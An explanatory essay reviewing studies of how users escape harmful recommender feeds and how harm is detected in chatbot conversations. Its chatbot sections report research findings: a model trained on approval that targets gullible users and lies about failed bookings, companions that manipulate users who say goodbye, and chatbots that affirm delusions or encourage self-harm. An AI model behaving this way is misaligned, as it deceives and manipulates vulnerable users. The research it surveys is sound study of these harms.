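When the choice is completely random, she gets the video one time in ten whatever she does. With little randomness, her actions either work very well or leave her with almost no chance. So randomness can raise a user's chance of getting the video without giving her more control. Curmei and colleagues measure control by "lift", the best-case probability divided by the starting probability. In the third column, lift is 1 when the choice is completely random, about 6 when β is 1 and over 400 when β is 4.

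They found the same pattern in a dataset of a million film ratings. More randomness raised reachability on average, and less randomness raised lift, although some of the largest lifts came from tiny starting probabilities. The results also depended on the type of model. In one that scores a film by the user's ratings of similar films, rating the next few recommendations had little effect because those films all resembled one another. Editing old ratings worked much better. This is a problem for someone in a rabbit hole, because most video apps let people respond to the next clip but few let them edit their older viewing history.

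In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to several rounds, so that it allows for users who steer their recommendations gradually. Using the same film ratings, they compared matrix factorisation, which represents each user and film as a list of numbers, with a recurrent neural network, which reads a user's history in order. Users had more control with matrix factorisation. However, other people could less easily disturb the neural network's recommendations by changing their own ratings, which also matters to a user who wants her own choices to shape what she sees.

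Sharma and colleagues write in their conclusion that more randomness gives users more control, but they measured the opposite. Many lifts were around 1,000 with little randomness (β = 5), while most were barely above 1 with more (β = 0.8). The measurements are more reliable than the conclusion because they agree with the earlier study and with the arithmetic in the table.

A user in trouble usually wants to see less of something. The useful figure for her is how low she can push the probability of seeing the harmful material with the actions the system allows, and a company could calculate it in the same way. If dieting videos still made up 10% of the feed when she chose the best possible actions, the feed would give her no adequate way to avoid them, and the company could know this without studying any users.

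### Simulated users who try to escape

In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (AAAI 2026), Feng, Xu and colleagues replace the perfect user with a simulated one. They had a language model play 200 users, with tastes taken from real people's histories, through eight rounds of recommendations. Each user went through the rounds twice, once with instructions to explore by choosing some items outside their usual taste, and once with instructions to rely on the recommender. The recommender retrained on the new choices in every round.

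The researchers count the different genres among each user's recommendations and call the result Bubble Escape Potential:

BEP = (1/T) × sum over rounds of (genres shown to users who try to escape ÷ genres shown to users who do not)

T is the number of rounds. If the explorers see 12 genres each in one round and the others see 10, that round contributes 1.2. A higher average is supposed to mean that a user who tries to escape can get further.

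The team tested six recommenders on film ratings and on Amazon book reviews. For films, random recommendation scored 1.35, while TiCoSeRec, a model that predicts from the order of a user's recent choices, scored 1.24. TiCoSeRec ranked a film the user had actually chosen in its top 20 about 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random recommendation. More accurate models generally scored lower, and the team concluded that accuracy conflicts with users' ability to escape.

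The score for random recommendation is odd, because the ratio should be about 1. A random recommender ignores what users do, so trying to escape from it has no effect. The likely explanation is that the researchers also gave the explorers the highest level of activity and the other users the lowest. More active users page through more recommendations, so they see more genres. If that is the reason, the measure mixes a system's responsiveness with the amount of browsing, and the difference between 1.35 and 1.24 is hard to interpret.

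A proof by Curmei and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that accuracy and control must conflict. It shows that a matrix factorisation model can be altered to make every item reachable without changing any of its predictions, provided users can rate enough varied items.

A popular remedy is to mix some random items into the feed. When Feng and colleagues replaced 30% of the recommendations with random ones, the score fell slightly, and it returned to its original level only when about 70% were random. Jiang and colleagues had likewise found in simulations that a few random items can help a recommender find what hooks a user.

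Even a better version of the measure would be little help in testing whether users can escape harm, because it counts genres. Suppose one list of 20 videos has nine about dieting and one from each of eleven other genres, while another has no dieting videos and covers six genres. The first list covers twelve genres and so counts as twice as varied, although a user recovering from an eating disorder would be much better off with the second. The measure would also give a good score every night to the woman who watches a wide mixture of clips until two in the morning, and it would make the clock enthusiast look trapped.

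### Using TikTok's own controls

On a real service, two people who press the same button have different histories, so a difference between their feeds afterwards may not be due to the button. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sends to report what an account has watched, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. As a check, they fetched the next 200 recommendations for an account that had watched cooking videos and for four clones of it. The clones were recommended about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts were.

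The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. A run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. One account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through the main feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. The team made four clones of it. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
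3. One clone from each pair went back to watching the topic, while its twin carried on as before.

In the first phase, the topic soon made up about 40% of the feed. In a preliminary test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that used the button, which was no higher than in a fresh account. Both methods worked, and the button was usually better.

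| Topic | Share of feed in phase 1 (fresh account) | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A "relapse" means that the clone that went back to watching saw significantly more of the topic than its twin. Some of this is expected, because an account that starts watching cooking videos again has given TikTok new evidence of interest, and someone who cooks more in winter benefits from the change. But if someone is trying to stop gambling and can't help looking at betting tips, one bad evening can outweigh 200 videos' worth of refusals.

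These results seem to conflict with the European Commission's view in November 2026 that the same button is ineffective against harmful content, but both could be right. The clones rejected a single, mostly harmless topic every time it appeared, which few people would do. The Commission was concerned about harmful material, which may be harder for TikTok's systems to recognise as one topic. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, a statistically detectable reduction can also fall well short of what a user expects from a button labelled "Not interested". TikTok keeps that button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it.

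### Searching for help and looking away

People in distress do other things besides pressing buttons. They search, and they linger or look away. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested both with 30 new TikTok accounts over the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account then went through 40 videos a day in one of three ways:

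- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest.
- Avoidant accounts did the opposite, skipping mental health videos after about seven seconds and watching the others for longer.
- Passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds.

With five accounts for each combination, the team collected 8,727 videos. This is the average share that its classifier labelled as being about mental health:

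| Behaviour | After a search expressing distress | After a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Passive | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Avoidant | 12.6% | 10.9% |

What the accounts watched mattered far more than what they had searched for, but the search did affect the mix of videos. Among engaged accounts, the classifier labelled 27% of all videos as potentially harmful after a distressed search and 18% after a search for help. The largest harmful categories were videos that encouraged self-diagnosis and videos that dismissed distress with relentless cheerfulness, but some concerned suicide or self-harm. A person who searches for help and then watches the recommended videos therefore gets more support, but still gets a good deal of harmful material.

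Jamie and colleagues also conclude that avoidance never clears the feed of mental health videos, and that a single search "leaves a lasting footprint", but the evidence for this is weaker. When they checked their classifier against one person's labels for 100 videos, it had found every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. The smallest numbers that fit these figures are 12 correct flags and 7 false ones, which would mean that it wrongly flagged 7 of the other 88 videos, or 8%. At that rate, a feed with no mental health videos would appear to contain 8%, and the avoidant accounts ended the week at roughly 8% to 12%. The team also didn't run any accounts that had never searched, so their results can't show how much of the remainder was due to the search.

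This objection doesn't explain the large gap between engaged and avoidant accounts, since classification errors would affect both. Looking away works on TikTok, at least for new accounts. But it requires a distressed person to control her attention all day, and someone who could do that reliably would need an exit less.

### When real users ask for less

Companies can test their controls on real users, and Meta recently published one such test. Instagram now shows people a list of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. When a user removes an interest, it stays removed until she reverses the decision, whatever she watches in the meantime. That is the right rule for someone who spends time on content against her better judgement. When users in a review rejected a listed interest, the most common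 reason (41% of rejections) was that they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it.

The existing filter did not always keep removed interests out of the feed. In a randomised experiment, Meta added a second step that lowers the ranking of similar videos. The share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day than with the filter alone, and 24.0% lower after 28 days. The paper gives only relative changes, so it is unclear how often removed interests still reappear. The 28-day result could mean a fall from 50% to 38%, which would still leave users without a reliable way to remove an interest, or from 5% to 3.8%, which would mean that removal usually works.

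Guo and colleagues found that on the day people added interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for 79.6% of those interests on average. An equivalent absolute figure for removals would be more useful for judging whether users can get out, and Meta must have the data to calculate it.

An even simpler check is whether a service shows users a video again after they have reported it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study using data from the video app Kuaishou, found that this had happened to 8% of users. A service has little excuse for failing this check, because recognising an identical video is far easier than classifying topics.

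### A cloned-account test with a pass mark

The audits suggest how to design a proper test. A company could run it by copying histories inside its own systems, which is easier than imitating an app's messages. (Whether outsiders can repeat such an audit as a service changes is a separate difficulty.)

1. Choose a topic that has harmed users and define it in writing. Have people label a sample of videos, including some from feeds without the topic, to measure how often the classifier raises false flags.
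2. Build up an account's history until the topic fills a steady share of its feed, then clone it. Run fresh accounts alongside to measure how common the topic is without that history.
3. Compare the clones' next 200 recommendations before treating them differently. If they don't match, start again.
4. Let some clones carry on as before. Have the others use the control on the first ten videos about the topic and never again.
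5. Split the clones that used the control. When the topic reappears, half of them skip it and half linger on it, as a person might who would rather not look.
6. Record 200 videos from each account after a day, a week and four weeks.
7. Repeat the whole procedure 20 times with new accounts, and treat each run as one result. Videos shown to the same account share its history, so counting them as independent would exaggerate the precision.

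The score is the share of the excess that the control removes:

share removed = (U − C) ÷ (U − B)

U is the topic's share of the feed in unchanged clones, C is its share in clones that used the control, and B is its share in fresh accounts. In the preliminary TikTok test, U was 30.5% and C was 16% for skipping. If B is 8.5%, skipping removed (30.5 − 16) ÷ (30.5 − 8.5), or 66%, of the excess. The "Not interested" button removed all of it, at least while the clones were pressing it.

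A reasonable pass mark is 80% after both one week and four weeks, for the clones that linger and for those that skip. The company should set the mark before it sees any results. It should require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above the mark, so that a control is unlikely to pass by luck. If results typically vary between runs by 20 percentage points, 20 runs will determine the average to within about nine points, and a control will need to average almost 90% to pass.

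The 80% threshold is arbitrary. If a topic fills 40% of the feed and its normal share is 2%, a control that just passes leaves it at 9.6%. That may be good enough for cooking videos, but for self-harm a regulator could fairly insist on 95%, which would leave 3.9%.

The company should also ask ordinary users to get rid of a topic and watch them try, because people may miss a control that software can find every time. If only 40% of users can find a button, it doesn't help the other 60%, even if it works perfectly. Third-party tools that filter a feed have the same weakness, because users have to know about them and install them.

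### Stopping for the night

Time limits and prompts to take a break are the relevant controls for people whose problem is when they use a product rather than what they see on it. TikTok introduced a prompt that appears by default after teenagers have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In the company's own experiment, average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to a complaint by the state of Kentucky described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

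An average can hide a large benefit to a few users. If 3% of teenagers had cut their use by 50 minutes and the rest had not changed theirs, the average would also have fallen by 1.5 minutes. TikTok could have checked this by looking at how the changes were distributed, especially among the heaviest users at night. The documents suggest it had other priorities. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that the company judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, which would mean the company had set a maximum for the reduction but no minimum.

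Prompts can look far more effective when researchers measure only the next few minutes. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) followed 104 adults for a week on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, their software chose one of three interventions at random: a pop-up suggesting a break, dark spots that gradually covered the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger. Half the sessions ended within 7 seconds of the pop-up, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 seconds for the spots.

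Those figures are impressive, but the study had no sessions without an intervention, so it can't show how many people were about to stop anyway. Participants also earned 50p for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling. This gave them a small financial reason to stop that ordinary users would not have.

How soon people started another long session is more informative. They did so within five minutes in 14% of cases and within ten in 17.5%, and the median break was 3.4 hours. But the software recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes, so someone who came straight back for three ten-minute sessions would appear to have taken a long break.

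In the same study, people with little impulsivity rated the types of intervention similarly, but highly impulsive people rated the plain pop-up best, perhaps because the gradual interventions were too subtle for them. If impulsive people are more likely to be stuck, a company that chose an intervention by average satisfaction could choose the wrong one for the users who need it most.

A better test would randomly leave some sessions without a prompt. For example, if 60% of prompted sessions and 45% of unprompted ones end within five minutes, and 14% of the people who stop in each group soon return, then 52% of people stay off the app with the prompt and 39% without it. The prompt's effect is 13 percentage points, but a study without the comparison group would have reported 60%.

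The test should also follow people until morning. If the woman in the invented app closes it at midnight and reopens it at 12.20, the prompt has failed, even if the first session was logged as a success. The test should compare total use after bedtime, hours without activity, and answers the next day about sleep and regret. Companies should test limits that users set for themselves separately from limits that the service imposes. People in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut down when they set their own limits, so the low figure for TikTok's prompt does not prove that limits in general are useless.

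### Leaving altogether

In the best-known case about obstacles to leaving a service, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid subscription for deliveries and video. The complaint alleged that people could join with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem. In 2022, Business Insider had reported from leaked documents that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process.

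Amazon simplified the cancellation process shortly before the lawsuit and denied breaking the law. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in customer refunds, and to provide an easy way to cancel. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury never decided whether cancelling had been unlawfully difficult.

Counting clicks, as the Commission did and as Chen and colleagues did for social media, shows that an obstacle exists. A company can measure how many people it stops by randomly assigning users who open the cancellation page to either the usual process or a single button. If 700 out of 1,000 complete the usual process and 900 out of 1,000 press the button, the usual process stops 200 in every 1,000 from cancelling. Some of them may be glad to have been reminded what they would lose, so the company should ask both groups a month later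 whether they are happy with the outcome. The same design would work for deleting an account, and for companion chatbots that respond to a goodbye with an appeal to stay.

Even if the page for closing an account had no obstacles, the user's friends would still be on the platform. Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors measured the effect of this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. With real money at stake, they asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have both their own accounts and the other students' accounts deactivated.

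| Average per student, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount the student would pay for everyone to leave, including the student | $28 | $10 |

Students who would not give up TikTok for less than $59 would, on average, pay to have it taken away from everybody. Economists would usually infer from the refusal that each student gets at least $59 worth of benefit from TikTok. But their willingness to pay for everybody to lose it implies that much of this apparent benefit is the avoidance of a loss that exists only because other people use TikTok. Bursztyn and co-authors call this a collective trap.

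The result shows that continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction, even in people with perfect self-control and a working delete button. It doesn't show that the apps harm anyone's health. A student may want everyone off TikTok so that friends would talk at dinner, for example. The result is also limited to students and a four-week break, and leaving permanently might be harder or easier.

### When an exit costs too much

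A viable exit has to work without requiring users to give up more than is reasonable, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. The price at which people would leave doesn't resolve this, because the $59 includes both ordinary enjoyment and contact with friends. A user can fairly be expected to give up some enjoyment in order to sleep, but losing contact with friends is much more to ask of a fifteen-year-old. A researcher could separate the two by asking for a person's price to leave alone and their price to leave together with close friends. The difference is roughly the value the person places on that contact.

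The effort of getting out also depends on how often a user has to repeat it. Pressing a button ten times is trivial if the topic then stays away, but it is unreasonable to expect a user to do so every evening for as long as she has the app. In the TikTok audits, skipping had this problem because the topic often returned once an account stopped skipping it. A time limit has the same problem if a tired user has to choose to obey it again each night.

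One practical standard is to follow harmed users who try an exit and check on them four weeks later. The exit was viable for those who are no longer being harmed and say it was worth the drawbacks. If users went back because they were missing messages or arrangements, and are being harmed again, it was not viable for them. People who returned happily and are no longer being harmed belong in neither group. A sceptic could object that this lets users define what is reasonable, and some will call any inconvenience unbearable. Researchers can partly answer this objection by asking users why they went back and checking their reasons against what the exit actually took away.

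The standard can also guide design. If most failures come from losing the group chat, the company can offer a version with messages and no feed, and test it on the same people. Users who switch to it can give up the videos without having to persuade anyone else to leave.

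## Detecting harmful patterns in conversations with AI chatbots

A video app chooses from videos other people have made, so its staff can label a dieting video once and then count who sees it. A chatbot writes each reply new for one person, and most of those replies look harmless on their own. If a man says that a colleague ignored him and the chatbot replies that this must have hurt, no reviewer would object. After forty such replies over a month, he may be convinced that the whole office is plotting against him, yet a reviewer might not find a single reply worth removing.

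Chatbot transcripts can contain some signs of harm that viewing logs lack. A viewing log may show that someone was still watching at two in the morning, but in a transcript she may say that she can't sleep, that her sister has stopped calling, or that she regrets sending a message the chatbot drafted. Companies can use language models to search for such remarks in far more conversations than their staff could read. Users may have told nobody else these things, so searching for them raises privacy problems that measuring watch time does not.

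### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

The company Anthropic led a very large study of this kind on its own chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each of these:

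- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages.

They also rated four circumstances that might make matters worse: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Every rating was none, mild, moderate or severe. For reliance, "mild" covers habitual checking, and "severe" covers someone who says they can't get through the day without the chatbot.

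The analysis had four steps:

1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. **Rating.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the rest and assigned the severity levels. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened.
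3. **Describing.** Opus wrote a short account of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. **Clustering.** Software turned these accounts into lists of numbers and grouped the similar ones, and a model summarised each group. The researchers read the summaries instead of the conversations.

When the researchers checked the models against human labels, screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, and over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Opus was also judging conversations with closely related models, and it may share their weaknesses. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

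| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.33%, or one in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | About 5% |
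| Any moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

In this sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. Typically, the user brought a suspicion, the chatbot endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. The false beliefs seldom began with the chatbot. Most patterns of reality distortion worsened as the conversation went on, while requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages more often stayed at the same level.

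### Potential harm, actual harm and approval

The potential for harm is very different from actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about an illness. The doctor could use this control to override the patient's wishes, but a good doctor doesn't.

Signs of actual distortion are closer to evidence of harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests or relatives a message that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The count is probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. People who have adopted a false belief are even less likely to report it as a problem, and most of the users who had adopted one continued to believe it.

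The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when users had accepted or acted on judgements they did not really share, and the models often recognised those cases by the users' regret. People may therefore approve of a harmful conversation until they discover the harm. This would be a particularly bad case of the general problem with ratings. The comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

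The study rates each conversation separately, which is its most important limit for finding people who are stuck. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from linking conversations by the same user, so the 1,140 severe cases could come from 1,140 people who each had one bad evening or from 100 people who came back night after night. The method can also miss someone completely. If a man opens a new chat each evening to ask whether his wife is lying, every one of those conversations may be rated no higher than "mild".

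### How training on approval can target vulnerable users

High approval for harmful conversations becomes dangerous if a company trains its chatbot on that approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A small chatbot answered simulated users, who gave each reply a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

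In one setting, users wrote about temptations such as drug use or theft, and all of them approved of encouragement to give in. The chatbot had been through safety training and at first gave sensible advice, but within a few further rounds of training it was encouraging them. The researchers then limited this preference to 2% of users, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Everyone else preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give the rest sound advice, since that combination earns the most approval. It could still do this without any mention of gullibility in the notes.

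Average scores are a poor way to detect a chatbot that harms only exploitable users. If 2% of users were exploitable and the chatbot harmed all of them, a random check of 200 users would include about four who were harmed. A chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it could improve the test scores. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In another, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking customers out of their trips.

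No real people took part, and real users probably reward harm less consistently than simulated ones. Anthropic's evidence on its own training also shows a weaker effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so on this test Claude's training signal did little to encourage or discourage them.

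A company that trains its chatbot on user feedback should test it on conversations with vulnerable users and report those results separately. *DelusionEval* (2026) offers material for such a test, using 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot build up false beliefs together. When it tested other chatbots on these histories, recent ones still behaved in ways typical of the spirals.

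### Flattery that stays within the facts

A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make a user's quarrel worse and also make the user more likely to return. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1.06 points on the study's rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, by 0.51. Despite the paper's title, an inclination to return after one chat isn't dependence.

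*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that checking that every reply is true would reduce delusional spirals but not end them. Even users who reason perfectly from what they hear could still spiral, because the chatbot can choose which facts to mention.

Suppose ten facts bear on a user's hunch. Each of the four favourable facts multiplies the odds that the hunch is right by 1.5, and each of the six unfavourable ones divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% and hears all ten ends up at 31%. If the chatbot mentions only the four favourable facts, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user ends up at 84%. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with this conversation, so to catch the problem a detector has to consider what the chatbot left out and whether it ever argues against the user.

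### What trials show about weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of how chatbot use affects people, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

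People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so growing loneliness may have led to the extra use rather than resulted from it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

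The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about voice and topic. At the same level of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but these differences shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. This mixed result complicates treating personal talk as a warning sign in a detector.

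Loneliness fell slightly on average across the whole trial, as did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

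In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. On most days they also felt less lonely than a comparison group, though loneliness fell in that group as well. But the trial *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* found that people became less lonely when they gave up chatbots. Both results could be right, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening and still replace a phone call that would have done more good over a month. A monitor that asked users how they felt only straight after a session would record the relief and miss any later harm.

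### What happens when a user says goodbye

Chatbot users sometimes say that they are about to leave, which people scrolling through a feed have no reason to do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations. A company can therefore record many attempts to stop, especially among its most engaged users, and see how its chatbot responds.

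The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companions don't have to behave this way.

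In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply and measured how long people stayed.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
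| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and annoyance led some people to send a few more messages. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

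The effect is large in relative terms but amounts to less than a minute and a half, after one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot. Nobody has shown that such replies keep people in a harmful state for weeks. Still, a company has no good reason to keep manipulative farewells. In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, they also made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company can easily log the time between a user's first goodbye and last message, and compare it with the time after a plain farewell.

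### Delusional spirals in chat logs

The most detailed evidence of severe harm comes from a few people who shared their entire chat histories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them to every message.

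The model marked 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may turn to it.

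Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

Automatic labels can be unreliable even in these logs, which come from people in serious trouble. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. The researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones.

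*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines how users and chatbots influence each other in logs of the same kind. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that starting a new conversation should interrupt a spiral if the chatbot has no memory, because it can no longer build on those messages. But one user in Moore and colleagues' study got the chatbot to write a text that would restore its personality, and pasted it into a series of new conversations. Someone rating those conversations separately would see several unusual chats instead of one continuing relationship.

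Evidence from individual replies becomes more useful as it accumulates. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied detectors for risky chatbot behaviour to 6,237 replies from DelusionEval's conversations. Detections clustered, with the same behaviour often recurring in the next reply and different kinds appearing together. The paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm, but repeated detections as useful for long-term monitoring.

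That is sensible, but all these logs come from people selected because something had gone wrong. They can't show how often people spend months in affectionate or mystical conversation with a chatbot and come to no harm. Anyone building a detector also needs logs from these unharmed users, or the detector may only learn to recognise enthusiasm.

### Reliance without harm

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a more mixed group of users in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were purely role-play. Human coders recorded 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as the only one who understands. They separately recorded harms from the relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or loss of confidence.

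At least one of the reliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. A detector that treated every sign of reliance as harm would be wrong most of the time. Harm can go unmentioned in a transcript, so the true gap may be smaller. The list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency", and this slight overlap makes the link between reliance and harm look stronger than it is.

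Five conversations contained 61% of the user messages that showed these behaviours. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion. It was also the hardest of the detectable behaviours for language models to identify, perhaps because it looks like ordinary friendliness.

The models reached the researchers' standard on 12 of the 14 behaviours, in tests where one message in five was a true example. In real use, where true examples are much rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false. The models failed on having no need to talk to other people, which the coders had found five times, and on returning compulsively, which they had found once. These two behaviours matter most for deciding whether someone is stuck. People seldom say that they are returning compulsively, but a company can see it in its session times without reading the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues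 likewise suggest combining transcripts with usage records and users' own reports.

### The rates OpenAI has published

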